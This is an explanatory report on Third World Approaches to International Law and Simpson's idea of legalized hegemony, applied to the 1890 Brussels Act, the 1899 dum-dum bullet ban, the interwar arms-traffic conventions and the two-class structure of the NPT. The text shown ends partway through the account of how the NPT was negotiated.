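# Third World Approaches to International Law and legalized hegemony in arms control, from colonial arms treaties to frontier AI

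## What Third World Approaches to International Law are, and what legalized hegemony means

Third World Approaches to International Law, or TWAIL, is a movement of scholars who study how international law creates and maintains the subordination of formerly colonized peoples. They argue that empire shaped the field's basic doctrines, including sovereignty, and that much of this influence outlasted colonial rule. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson set out the related idea of legalized hegemony, an order in which a few powerful states hold legal privileges and weaker states recognize their superior status.

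Both ideas apply to arms control because an arms treaty often permits a weapon to some states and denies it to the rest, and somebody has to decide which states belong in each group. In 1890 colonial powers decided which parts of Africa could import modern rifles. The drafters of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made a similar decision about nuclear weapons, and governments now argue over who may have the means to build the most capable AI systems. Disputes about such rules are mostly about when ranking states is a safeguard and when it is a privilege that its holders have written into law.

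Scholars usually judge legalized hegemony against sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing whatever their power. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organization on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". The same Charter gives five of those members permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. Much of the literature is about how both provisions can be law at once.

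### Origins and disagreements

The name TWAIL dates from the 1990s, but the tradition goes back to decolonization. In 1955 Asian and African governments met at Bandung, in Indonesia, to set out, apart from the Western and Soviet blocs, how newly independent states wanted the world to run. Lawyers from those states spent the next two decades trying to turn that program into law. They pressed to make self-determination a binding norm and, in the 1970s, for a New International Economic Order, a set of proposals to rewrite economic rules in poorer countries' favor. Some worked inside the institutions they criticized. The jurist Georges Abi-Saab compared the job to operating behind enemy lines. Anghie, Chimni and colleagues, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a research handbook on TWAIL, explain that he meant only that international lawyers work on ground the enemy controls, not that they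 collaborate with the enemy.

The campaign for a new economic order failed, and by the 1990s the liberal program of free trade, investor protection and democratic government had no organized rival. A younger group of scholars met at Harvard Law School on 7 and 8 March 1997 to ask what was left of the Third World tradition. In a vision statement, they objected to the dominance of European and North American voices in the field and called for a critique of the legal structures that reproduce hierarchy. They also warned that members might not agree on content, direction or strategy, and members have since disagreed. Scholars now call the decolonization lawyers TWAIL I and the 1997 generation TWAIL II.

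TWAIL scholars are united by the claim that the formal end of colonial rule did not end colonial relations. They often start with who gains and who loses under a rule, then trace how the law produced that result. Much of this work is historical. Orford (2012), in *The Past as Law or History*, treats the question of whether decolonization ever fully happened as a critical intervention in present politics, and points out that lawyers and historians approach the same old texts quite differently. A TWAIL reading of a nineteenth-century treaty is usually an argument about law now in force. The author therefore needs to explain how the old rule led to the new one, as well as show that they are alike, and a skeptical reader should check that explanation.

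TWAIL scholars disagree most sharply about the state. TWAIL I's main goal was to win sovereignty. TWAIL II authors still consider that goal essential, but many also criticize the governments that achieved it. In *Response by Professor Antony Anghie*, a reply to a symposium marking twenty years of his best-known book, Anghie calls sovereignty "the beginning point for everything else" but also says that post-colonial states reproduce imperial practices, with minorities and Indigenous peoples often the worst victims. One of his examples, from Sahiba Maqbool's symposium paper, is that India supports its claim to Kashmir with the doctrine of state succession, which former colonial powers once used to pass their debts on to new states. Anghie notes that Chinese scholars have welcomed his history of imperial law but resisted his critique of sovereignty. This disagreement matters for arms control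 because the party that complains of discrimination is nearly always a government, and its own minorities might not choose it to speak for them.

Haskell (2015), in *TRAIL-ing TWAIL*, finds a paradox at the center of the literature. TWAIL scholars describe international law as a means of perpetuating inequality and oppression, yet they regularly appeal to it as a force for emancipation. Anghie, in response, does not want to repudiate the present system. He thinks lawyers should use the protections it offers, foremost among them sovereign equality and human rights, and call for more drastic change when these seem insufficient. This is a sensible working position more than a theory, since it gives an advocate no way to tell when the protections are insufficient.

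A smaller dispute is over the term "Third World," which some people find insulting. Anghie and colleagues keep it because it names the political project that began at Bandung better than "Global South" does. They also concede that the most widely read TWAIL scholarship comes largely from people who trained or work in the Global North, and they distinguish caring about Third World interests from claiming to represent the Third World.

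### Anghie's argument

The movement's most influential general theory is in Anghie's 2005 book, *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*. Anghie argues that the colonial encounter shaped international law from the beginning. International lawyers had to decide how to treat peoples they did not regard as equals, and their decisions gave sovereignty much of its content. In the conventional account, by contrast, European states developed international law to keep order among equal sovereigns, and it later spread to everyone else.

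Anghie's account starts with the distinction European jurists drew between civilized and uncivilized peoples, using Europe's picture of itself as the standard. This distinction could work through inclusion as well as open exclusion. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria accepted that the peoples of the Americas had reason and so fell under a law common to all humanity. But the law he described also gave Spaniards a right to travel and trade among them, and resistance to that right could justify war. In Anghie's reading, including the peoples of the Americas in a universal law exposed them to lawful conquest.

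The line determined what rights a state had. By the nineteenth century, only members of the "family of nations" enjoyed full sovereignty. Parfitt (2013) recounts in *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns* that China, Siam and the Ottoman Empire counted as "semi-barbarous" and so as only partly sovereign, and even then only in the eyes of states that chose to recognize them. Existing members decided which states to admit by granting or withholding recognition.

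The gap between the ranks then became a reason for supervision. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under mandates, under which an outside power governed each one in the name of its inhabitants' "well-being and development". Anghie argues that the mandates created lasting economic dependence, and that the Palestine Mandate of 1920 was an early version of sovereignty subordinated to outsiders and subject to their conditions.

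Officials eventually stopped talking about civilization, but Anghie argues that the same operation continues today in other terms. Lawyers and institutions contrast developed states with undeveloped ones, or law-abiding states with rogues, and prescribe intrusive reform for the states they find lacking. He calls this the "dynamic of difference", in which jurists posit a gap between a universal standard and a backward society and then devise techniques for closing it.

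The nineteenth-century part of this argument is well supported, because jurists of the time wrote down what they were doing. The claim about later law needs more proof. A modern rule may sort states by a date or a technical capability without mentioning their culture, and its defenders can fairly say that the criterion means what it appears to mean. Critics then have to show that the neutral criterion serves the same function as the older cultural distinctions.

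### Three kinds of equality

International lawyers often invoke sovereign equality but seldom say what it consists of. Simpson divides it into formal, legislative and existential equality. An unsigned 2008 blog review of his book, also titled *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, explains the division well.

Formal equality is equality before a court, where each state can assert whatever rights it has on the same terms as any other. When Nauru, a tiny Pacific island country, took Australia to the International Court of Justice over Nauru's phosphate lands, both pleaded under the same rules. Formal equality doesn't determine how many rights each state has. A court could impartially apply a treaty that gave five states more rights than all others.

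Legislative equality means that a state is bound only by norms it consents to, and that no state has more legal weight than another when states make new norms.

Existential equality is independence in the ordinary sense, meaning that every state may choose its own political, social and economic arrangements. The International Court of Justice relied on this idea in the 1980s in *Nicaragua v. United States*, when it refused to treat a government's political doctrine as a breach of international law. *A political theory of state equality* defends the idea on the ground that political communities deserve respect even when they are not democratic or particularly just, because worthwhile politics is so often a response to injustice.

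### Legalized hegemony, part by part

Simpson argues that international law has contained two kinds of legal hierarchy alongside equality since 1815. Legalized hegemony, as Simpson defines it, requires "a powerful elite of states whose superior status is recognised by minor powers". The minor powers accept this superiority as a political fact, and it gives the elite "certain constitutional privileges, rights and duties". The elite states follow "a rough principle of sovereign equality" among themselves.

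The word *constitutional* distinguishes legalized hegemony from plain dominance. A state with the largest navy often gets its way, but the navy gives it no legal right to. A permanent member of the Security Council has such a right. The Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions or authorize force, and any one of the five permanent members can veto the decision. This hierarchy reduces legislative equality, because five states have more weight than the others and the Council can bind a state that had no say in the decision. The standard reply is that every UN member consented when it joined. The veto can also protect weak states, since a single permanent member can block coercive measures against them.

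Formal equality among the great powers is an important part of legalized hegemony. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, where the victors over Napoleon rearranged Europe, the great powers could settle their own disputes only by treating one another as formal equals. In 1945 Britain and France got the same Security Council veto as the United States and the Soviet Union, though nobody thought they were as strong. According to the blog review of *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, Simpson explains that the great powers wanted privilege to follow power only up to a point, because they did not want to lose their privilege if their power later declined.

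Legalized hegemony also requires the great powers to act in concert over the long term, with an interest in the system as a whole. Nabati (2003), reviewing Simpson's book in *Gerry Simpson, Great Powers and Outlaw State*, reports that they see themselves as acting for a community of interests, or even for humanity. This self-image has some legal footing because the definition mentions duties, but those duties are weak if only the great powers can enforce them against themselves.

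Recognition by weaker states is the hardest element to define. Simpson's (2004) chapter on the San Francisco conference of 1945, *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations Charter*, shows how legalized hegemony gained legitimacy there despite the weaker powers' reluctance. Smaller states tried to dilute the veto, change the Security Council's membership, constrain its powers and strengthen the General Assembly. Only the effort to strengthen the Assembly had any success, and it was limited. The smaller states signed the Charter anyway, so recognition in this sense is compatible with resentment. The German jurist Heinrich Triepel, whom Simpson quotes in later work, set a stricter standard. He held that hegemony exists where a feeling of oppression has changed into "joyful subordination", and the smaller states at San Francisco showed little joy.

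Recognition is still a real condition, because states have withheld it. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, the smaller states had equal votes and used them to block a permanent arbitral court whose design would have ranked them below the great powers. Small states probably had more to lose by refusing in 1945. Refusal in 1907 left them without a court, but in 1945 it risked leaving them with no general postwar organization, or outside one. Signatures on an unequal treaty are weaker evidence of recognition when refusing would have left the signatories worse off.

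### Anti-pluralism and the outlaw state

The other hierarchy in Simpson's account is anti-pluralism, which denies some states full legal standing and so reduces their existential equality. In the definition that Nabati quotes, the ground for this denial is a "moral or political incapacity", such as being uncivilized, undemocratic or inclined to aggression. States judged this way become outlaw states, outside the community of law-abiding ones, and lose rights that others keep.

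In the nineteenth century, states were judged by a test of civilization, which in practice often meant granting foreigners the rights that Europeans expected at home. A state that failed could face unequal treaties, foreign courts on its own soil and possibly intervention. The drafters of the UN Charter, by contrast, refused to make democratic government a condition of membership. Simpson sees the older attitude returning in the 1990s, and his main example is the sanctions on Iraq. He describes the result as a "bifurcated legal order" in which liberal states cooperate more closely under law than before, while states under suspicion are treated more like offenders under surveillance, constantly monitored and occasionally subjected to violence.

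His definition combines a complaint about what a state does (aggression) with a judgment about what it is (undemocratic or uncivilized). Anyone who uses the concept has to distinguish the two, because a government that has invaded its neighbor has weaker grounds for objecting to restrictions than one whose constitution others merely dislike.

The two hierarchies and the principle of equality make up what Simpson calls juridical sovereignty, a regime "in which the rights and duties of states can vary".

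### Where Simpson and TWAIL part

*New Approaches to the History of International Law*, a 2006 review essay in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, discussed Anghie's and Simpson's books together. Anghie and Simpson both distrust the textbook account of equality and treat "civilization" as a device for keeping people out.

Simpson's account is less critical than TWAIL's. Nabati quotes his statement that *Great Powers and Outlaw States* does not ask whether great-power hegemony has had good consequences, or whether some states ought to be treated as outlaws. In the book's foreword, the jurist James Crawford called its method a "descriptive sociology of the international legal system". TWAIL scholars ask both questions, and they want the system changed. The two accounts also disagree on chronology. Simpson says that Europe dealt with non-Europeans as legal and moral equals before 1815.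 The blog review of the book calls that claim extremely problematic after Anghie's work, and it is hard to defend if Anghie is right about Vitoria.

Parfitt's deeper objection is that treating legalized hegemony as only unequal power in legal form blames power and largely excuses law. Simpson also leaves out unrecognized territories on the ground that they are outside the sovereignty system, but Parfitt argues that admitting such territories creates the hierarchy. She divides states into "standard-setters", the old European powers whose own features became the criteria for statehood, and "standard-takers", which gained entry by reforming themselves to meet those criteria or promising to do so. When a standard-taker breaks that promise, sovereign equality permits intervention to enforce it. Very few states have moved from the periphery to full equality; her examples are the United States and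 Japan.

If Simpson's account is complete, a treaty without a privileged class of states is free of the problem. On Parfitt's view, the conditions of entry could still rank states, even where every party has the same rights on paper. Her account explains more, which makes it harder to test. Simpson's is easier to test because his definition has separate parts, and a treaty can fail to meet one of them.

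### Objections and a reply

The Marxist blog review of *Great Powers and Outlaw States* makes the most searching criticism of the definition. Simpson requires the great powers to act in concert, which excludes the Cold War, when the superpowers were very strong but did not run the system together. His timeline therefore has legalized hegemony on paper in 1945, only political hegemony from 1946 to 1987, and legalized hegemony in practice only from 1987 to 1998. The arrangement made at Vienna also lasted less than fifty years, so the concept covers rather little of the two centuries of international law it is supposed to describe. The reviewer doubts that even the years from 1987 to 1998 qualify, since Soviet consent to the 1991 Iraq war may have reflected Moscow's weakness more than shared purpose.

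This is a serious problem for arms control in particular, because the NPT, which the two superpowers drafted together, falls in the middle of the excluded period. One solution is to look for concert subject by subject, since rivals may act together on one danger while opposing each other on nearly everything else. That loosens Simpson's definition but seems to better match how arms treaties come about.

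The same reviewer complains that Simpson calls the defenders of equality "legalists" or "idealists" and the advocates of hegemony "pragmatists" or "realists", though a Third World lawyer may appeal to equality for practical reasons. The reviewer also asks why powerful states would bother with law when they could often get what they want without it, a question Simpson leaves open. The reviewer suggests that legal form may bring legitimacy, that a declining power may want its position in writing, or that weaker states may want to bind a strong or rising power to them through a legal alliance. The last suggestion is the most useful because it gives weak states a motive other than fear or deference for recognizing an elite.

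Finally, the reviewer asks what keeps producing the pattern, and asks TWAIL to explain this too. Activists should be very wary of using international law if colonialism is built into its form, but they should fight over it as hard as they can if powerful states merely forced colonial aims into a law that could have served others. Historical studies that only show a long association between law and empire do not settle which is true.

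In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, a short paper that appeared in 2013, Simpson (2012) returns to his 2004 book in light of two sympathetic critics and cites reviews by Mortimer Sellers (2005) and Tony Carty. He restates the book's definition of legalized hegemony and suggests that preventive self-defense, the claim that a state may strike before any attack is imminent, might be seen as an attempt to extend it. On his own terms it can only be an attempt because, as he says, the doctrine is not at all widely accepted. He also comes closer to the questions of value that the book avoided, considering how to constrain hegemony when it threatens the rule of law and how to promote it when it might secure some more important political end. Pieter Kooijmans, whose 1964 study of state equality partly prompted the paper, had already accepted that some inequalities need legal approval because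 the legal order cannot succeed without them. Defenders of unequal arms treaties usually make a version of that argument.

### Five questions to ask of a two-tier regime

The arguments above suggest five questions to ask about any regime that allows some states a technology and limits it for the rest. The questions were chosen for this report, and neither Simpson nor the TWAIL scholars propose them as a test.

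1. **Who drew the line between ranks, and by what criterion?** Parfitt's standard-setters turned a description of themselves into a rule for everyone. A criterion that its authors already satisfy may still be a good one, but it needs a justification that would persuade somebody on the other side of the line.

2. **Did lower-ranked states take part and agree?** A state may have a seat at the conference and no real influence over the text, or a vote and no tolerable way to use it against the proposal. The Hague in 1907 and San Francisco in 1945 mark out the range.

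3. **Can a state change rank?** Japan eventually met the standard of civilization. No amount of growth or good conduct gives a state a permanent seat on the Security Council without an amendment to the Charter, which the present holders can veto.

4. **What does the upper rank owe, and who can enforce it?** Simpson's definition includes duties as well as privileges. Formal equality helps the lower rank here only if the duty is definite enough for a court to apply and some court has jurisdiction over the powerful party.

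5. **Is a state punished for what it did or for what it is?** Restrictions that answer a specific breach can end when the breach does. Restrictions that rest on a government's character have no such natural end, and in practice the accusers often cite conduct and character together.

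## Colonial arms treaties, 1890–1925

On 2 July 1890, seventeen governments signed a treaty in Brussels to suppress the African slave trade. It also restricted imports of firearms into most of Africa. Merchants could still sell old-fashioned muskets there, but not modern rifles, and colonial officials decided who qualified for an exception.

The American text, U.S. Statutes at Large's *General Act—Slave Trade*, lists the United States, the main European powers, Russia, Persia and the Ottoman Empire among the signatories. Only two signatories were even nominally African governments. One was the Congo Free State, whose sovereign was the king of the Belgians. The other was Zanzibar, whose two delegates, Sir John Kirk and William Goehring, also represented Britain and Germany.

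### The Brussels Act

Article I of the Brussels Act of 1890 lists seven ways to fight the slave trade, and restricting firearms comes last. The first is building up administrative, judicial, religious and military services in African territories under "the sovereignty or protectorate of civilized nations". Next come fortified stations, railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and mobile columns of troops. Under Article II, the stations were also to shelter the local population, arbitrate wars between tribes, teach farming and trades, protect commerce and supervise labor contracts. Doing all this would have meant occupying the interior. *Zoning Control* (2022), a legal history of the Act, treats it as the successor and necessary counterpart to the Berlin Act of 1885, in which the powers agreed on rules for their expansion in Africa.

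The arms rules applied between 20° north and 22° south, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, and on islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. This zone covered roughly the part of Africa from the Sahara to the Limpopo River, excluding the Mediterranean coast and what is now South Africa.

Under the official British text, printed in the London Gazette in May 1892, importers had to deposit every firearm in a public warehouse under state control, at their own expense. Officials had to withhold "all arms of precision, such as rifles, magazine-guns, or breech-loaders", whole or in pieces, and their ammunition. Governments could still arm their own forces. Private persons could have a modern gun if they gave sufficient guarantees that nobody else would get it, and travelers could have one if their government declared that it was only for self-defense. Officials registered and stamped each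 of these guns and issued a five-year license, which they could revoke for abuse.

Everyone else could buy only smooth-bored flintlocks and common "trade powder". Local authorities chose the regions where merchants could sell these, and had to exclude any region where the slave trade went on. The Bemba, in what is now northeastern Zambia, acquired many guns, but their muskets were too poor to help them much against better-armed European forces.

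These articles do not mention race. An African could in principle have offered the guarantees that the treaty required, but a colonial official would have decided whether they were sufficient. The powers also did not confine the rules to their recognized possessions. In 1894, a member of the British Parliament asked about parts of East Africa outside the protectorates of Uganda and Zanzibar. The government answered that parties to the Act could stop the arms traffic wherever they were able to exercise authority, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

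The signatories justified the restrictions in Article VIII by saying that experience had shown firearms played a "pernicious and preponderating part" in the slave trade and in wars between African peoples, and that those peoples could not survive unless the arms trade was restricted. This is a serious argument, and other articles support it. Each party had a year to enact or propose criminal penalties for slave hunters and for those who transported and sold their captives. Fugitive slaves who asked for protection at an official station had a right to it. These provisions are hard to explain if the anti-slavery purpose was only a cover.

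The two levels of restriction suggest how the treaty's purposes combined. A ban on all gun sales in slave-trading regions follows directly from the anti-slavery argument. The rifle ban covered the whole zone, including peaceful districts, and fits the aim of protecting colonial rule at least as well as the aim of ending the slave trade. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, had already decided to limit the trade in precision arms so that Arabs in East Africa could not arm themselves against Europeans. The rifle ban also had an anti-slavery use, since a rifle sold in a peaceful district could reach a raider in the next one. But it kept rifles from communities that wanted to defend themselves against raiders, and the treaty offered them refuge at a colonial station instead. The drafters did not include their own wars of conquest among the wars they proposed to prevent.

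Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, places the Act within two larger systems. The Act was an attempt to attach a rule about arms sales to an established norm against slavery. It was also part of a much broader effort to keep firearms from colonial subjects, in a period that historians often describe as one of free trade in arms. That effort was in turn part of what Cooper calls arms control as governmentality, a term from Michel Foucault for governing people by classifying and managing them. Officials decided which "gradations of people" could own, trade and use which grades of weapon, and in what circumstances.

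Cooper also argues that the powers implemented the Act more extensively than scholars have recognized. Wider implementation makes it more likely both that the Act kept some guns from slave raiders and that it disarmed people who were not raiding anyone. Cooper concludes that humanitarian arms control can reflect good and bad norms together, and that it is not necessarily incompatible with colonialism or racism.

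### Expanding bullets at The Hague

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments argued about which ammunition their own armies could use. Expanding bullets, or dum-dums, have a metal jacket that leaves the tip of the core exposed, so they spread on impact and make a larger wound. British forces had used them on India's northwest frontier and in Sudan, complaining that the fully jacketed .303 bullet often went through a charging man without stopping him.

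The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the subject of the dum-dum bullet. Sir John Ardagh, the British military delegate, answered that the evidence against it came from experiments with a different bullet, and that the British public would never accept a projectile that caused useless suffering. He also argued that British soldiers needed the dum-dum against "savage races", because ordinary bullets did not protect them from a determined enemy. This argument caused general consternation, and Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, called such ideas contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

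Ardagh's technical complaint had some merit. Paul von Bruns, a surgeon at Tübingen, had fired soft-nosed bullets into animal carcasses, and British surgeons pointed out that these were not the army's ammunition. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that delegates were condemning the dum-dum without proof that it was needlessly cruel. Few other armies used expanding bullets in combat, so their governments gave up little by accepting a ban. *The Spectator*, a British weekly, reported on 24 June that Ardagh and his American colleague were in a minority of two. Within days, according to Hansard, the Irish politician John Dillon asked in the House of Commons whether Ardagh had spoken with the government's authority.

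The two camps were not simply racists and humanitarians. Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who had appealed to the conference for a ban, thought the bullets might be excusable against "fanatical barbarians" but dreaded their use in European wars. Two British defenders of the dum-dum, J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker, rejected that distinction, arguing that if soldiers could use it on Black men, it could not be wrong to use it on white men. Ardagh's colonial argument may also have been partly a pretext, since diplomatic correspondence gives some reason to think that Britain wanted advanced ammunition for a European war too, to make up for its small army.

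Britain lost the vote, but the Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* bound its parties only "in the case of a war between two or more" of them. It therefore did not cover a campaign against an African or Asian people outside the treaty system. The 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration, which banned small explosive projectiles, was already reciprocal in the same way, so the delegates did not invent this limit for colonial purposes. Still, a people could benefit from reciprocity only if existing states recognized it as a state, and Parfitt locates the hierarchy in that requirement.

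The exception did not last. Britain acceded to the ban in August 1907 (UK Treaty Series, 1907), by which time its army had given up plans to use expanding bullets in combat. The International Committee of the Red Cross now regards the ban as customary law, binding on every state in both civil and international wars. The United States disagrees and considers such bullets unlawful only if they are calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. On either view, an enemy's supposed level of civilization no longer affects whether the bullets are lawful.

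### From Saint-Germain to Geneva

The First World War left huge surplus stocks of weapons. British officials feared that these would reach "undesirable hands" and lead to anti-colonial uprisings in Africa and Asia (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). They turned to France, which had faced protests against conscription in its African colonies, and the two governments submitted a draft treaty in April 1919. Twenty-eight countries signed the resulting Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition at Saint-Germain-en-Laye on 10 September.

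The convention had two purposes, each with its own supporters. The first was to require a government license for arms exports anywhere and have a central office at the League of Nations publish the licenses, which pleased advocates of disarmament. The second was to create stricter "prohibited zones", which for Britain and France covered colonial possessions, especially in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. A paper submitted to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives explained that this second part merely revised and extended the 1890 rules.

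The convention never came into force because the United States would not ratify it. According to Zanders, American officials wanted to remain free to arm either side in a conflict and to supply countries outside the treaty, many of them in Latin America. They also objected to reporting to the League and denied that the federal government could control private arms manufacturers as the convention required. Zanders does not list the zones among their objections. The imperial powers still agreed to honor the convention's provisions informally.

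A second conference met in Geneva in May and June 1925, with forty-four delegations, including Persia's. In 1890 Persia had signed the Brussels Act as one of the powers restricting arms in Africa. By 1925 it was an independent member of the League, and it was asking the other governments to leave it out of the prohibited zone. An India Office file, catalogued in the Qatar Digital Library as *Arms Traffic Convention* (1925), records that in April the British government was ready to support this request. Britain wanted strict regulation of the private arms trade from Russia to India through Persia, and apparently thought that Persia's cooperation would protect India better than its inclusion in the zone. Persia's chance of moving up in rank thus depended on what Britain needed.

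*Control of Arms Traffic* (1925), a cable printed in New Zealand's Manawatu Times, reported that the Persian delegate, General Habibullah, had withdrawn because the conference had adopted articles on supervising the Persian Gulf and the Sea of Oman. Persia considered them "derogatory to her sovereign rights and dignity". Including a country in a zone implied that its government could not control arms by itself and that others should do it instead. In the Gulf, those others would presumably have been mainly the British navy. Persia could refuse to sign, as almost no African ruler had been able to do in 1890, but refusing would not have kept foreign patrols away from its coast.

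Smaller states had more success in negotiations over poison gas. The United States proposed adding chemical weapons to the arms traffic convention. Delegates saw that a country with an advanced chemical industry could then make as much gas as it liked, while a country without one could not import any to retaliate with. They also could not find a way to separate military chemicals from commercial ones, since the compounds were the same. They therefore took gas out of the convention and wrote a separate protocol that banned its use, with the same rule for every party. The protocol is still in force, though the convention never took effect.

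### How much continued

Ritu Mathur, a scholar of international relations, makes a broader claim than Cooper. She draws on Anghie and on postcolonial writers such as Homi Bhabha and Ashis Nandy to argue that the usual histories of arms control hardly mention the colonial violence behind it. In her account, colonial powers used humanitarian language to disarm the people they ruled, and modern arms control grew out of that practice. She traces the idea of a standard of civilization through later efforts to regulate weapons and Western fears about the spread of nuclear arms, and has asked whether human rights now serve as a new such standard.

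This argument is persuasive about the early treaties, whose drafters wrote "civilization" into the text. As with Anghie's theory, the claim about later rules needs more proof, and the documentary record has a gap. The 1919 convention openly built on the Brussels Act, and the 1925 conference was a second attempt at the 1919 convention, but neither interwar agreement came into force. Claims about the period after 1925 therefore depend more on resemblance to the earlier treaties than on legal descent from them.

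In 1890 the holders of modern rifles agreed not to supply them to others and exempted their own forces. Later arms treaties have often closely resembled this arrangement. Registration, licenses and promises not to pass a weapon on have also survived, but they are weaker evidence of continuity, because any fair system for controlling a dangerous trade would need them too.

Unequal arms law also developed from the disarmament of defeated enemies. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany, an industrial power with the world's leading chemical industry, to make or import chemical weapons, while the victors kept theirs. A later treaty that restricts one state and spares others may derive more from Versailles than from the Brussels Act.

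The Brussels Act does badly on nearly all five questions. The largest difference is in who took part. The powers chose the criterion, and the people it restricted neither negotiated the Act nor agreed to it. Under the firearms articles, a community could not earn access to rifles by good conduct. Only the ban on selling flintlocks in slave-trading regions depended on what people there were doing. In return, the colonial powers promised to suppress the slave trade "gradually, as circumstances may permit", which is too vague for a court to enforce even if Africans had been able to bring a case.

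By contrast, the states that the NPT bars from having nuclear weapons are parties to it, and they can invoke its terms against the states that kept such weapons. Critics can still question how freely they consented, but cannot equate them with the colonized peoples of 1890, who could neither sign nor refuse to sign.

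## The two classes of state in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states and gives each class different duties. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

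Nearly all non-nuclear-weapon states have stayed in the treaty, though many of them call it unjust. Critics attribute this mainly to pressure from powerful states, while defenders point to the security that members get from the treaty.

### Unequal duties

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also bars them from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire these weapons. The article does not limit how many weapons a nuclear-weapon state builds for itself. Because the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, one nuclear-weapon state may help another design and manufacture weapons.

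Under Article II, the other half of this promise, a non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The ban extends to "other nuclear explosive devices", including those meant for peaceful purposes such as digging a canal. Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, points out that the treaty never defines "manufacture". On a narrow reading, a state breaks Article II only when it completes or explodes a device, but on a broad reading it might do so much earlier, by enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

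Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, to verify that none of it goes into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspectors. There is little point in verifying that a state has no weapons program when the treaty lets it have one, but the exemption also spares the five some of the cost and intrusion that other states' nuclear industries have to accept.

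In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", if they comply with Articles I and II. All parties must also facilitate exchanges of equipment, materials and information, with regard for the needs of developing areas. The extent of the right is still disputed, most prominently over Iran's claim that it includes enrichment. Non-nuclear states could not have nuclear explosives for mining or construction, but Article V promised them the benefits of such explosions from others, at a price that excluded research costs.

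Under Article VI, "each of the Parties" undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The wording covers all parties equally, but only a state with nuclear weapons can give them up. Article VI sets no deadline, although the drafters clearly knew how to write one. Article III gave the original non-nuclear parties 180 days to start negotiating their inspection agreements and another eighteen months to bring them into force, so only the weaker class had a timetable. The Marshall Islands later took the separate question of whether a court can enforce Article VI to the International Court of Justice.

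### China, India and the amendment rule

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967.

China qualifies as a nuclear-weapon state because it exploded its first device in October 1964. The government in Beijing was then revolutionary and on bad terms with both superpowers, and the government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. None of this affected China's status under the treaty, which it refused to join until 1992 and then joined as a nuclear-weapon state.

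India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state covers any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose, but only if the state exploded it before 1 January 1967. India would therefore still be a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty even if it built a larger arsenal than Britain's. It can join at any time, but only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

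No other state can therefore become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Under the treaty's wording, a recognized nuclear-weapon state also cannot lose that status, because the definition depends on a past explosion rather than on its current arsenal. Britain would still meet the definition if it scrapped all its warheads.

A fixed date is easy to apply, and nobody has to judge whether a government is responsible enough to have the bomb. An open definition would also have given legal status to any state that carried out a test, which would have been strange in a treaty against proliferation. When the American and Soviet chairmen of the Geneva talks submitted their joint draft on 24 August 1967, the date had passed almost eight months earlier, so no government could race to meet it. American diplomats received instructions to seek other governments' support for the draft, according to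 the *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The two superpowers had good reason to close the class, but this does not explain why its existing members should stay in it forever.

Parties can change the definition only by the procedure in Article VIII. Any party could, for example, propose moving the date to 1975 to admit India, and a third of the membership, now 64 states, could demand a conference to consider the proposal. Approval would require a majority of all parties, now 96, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. France could therefore defeat the amendment by voting no, even if the other 190 parties voted yes. It could also vote yes and then stop the amendment by not ratifying it, because the change takes effect only after all five nuclear-weapon states have ratified. Any of the five could block a deadline for disarmament in the same way.

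The five nuclear-weapon states can always block an amendment to the treaty. A non-nuclear state can do so only if it is on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. Article VIII does protect weaker states by binding only those that ratify an amendment, so the five cannot use one to impose new duties on a government that refuses them.

### How non-nuclear states helped make the distinction

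Two sets of negotiations produced the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out between themselves what both could accept, and the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee debated the terms in Geneva. Five of the committee's members came from the Western alliance, although one of them, France, never took its seat. Five came from the Soviet bloc, and eight were non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt).

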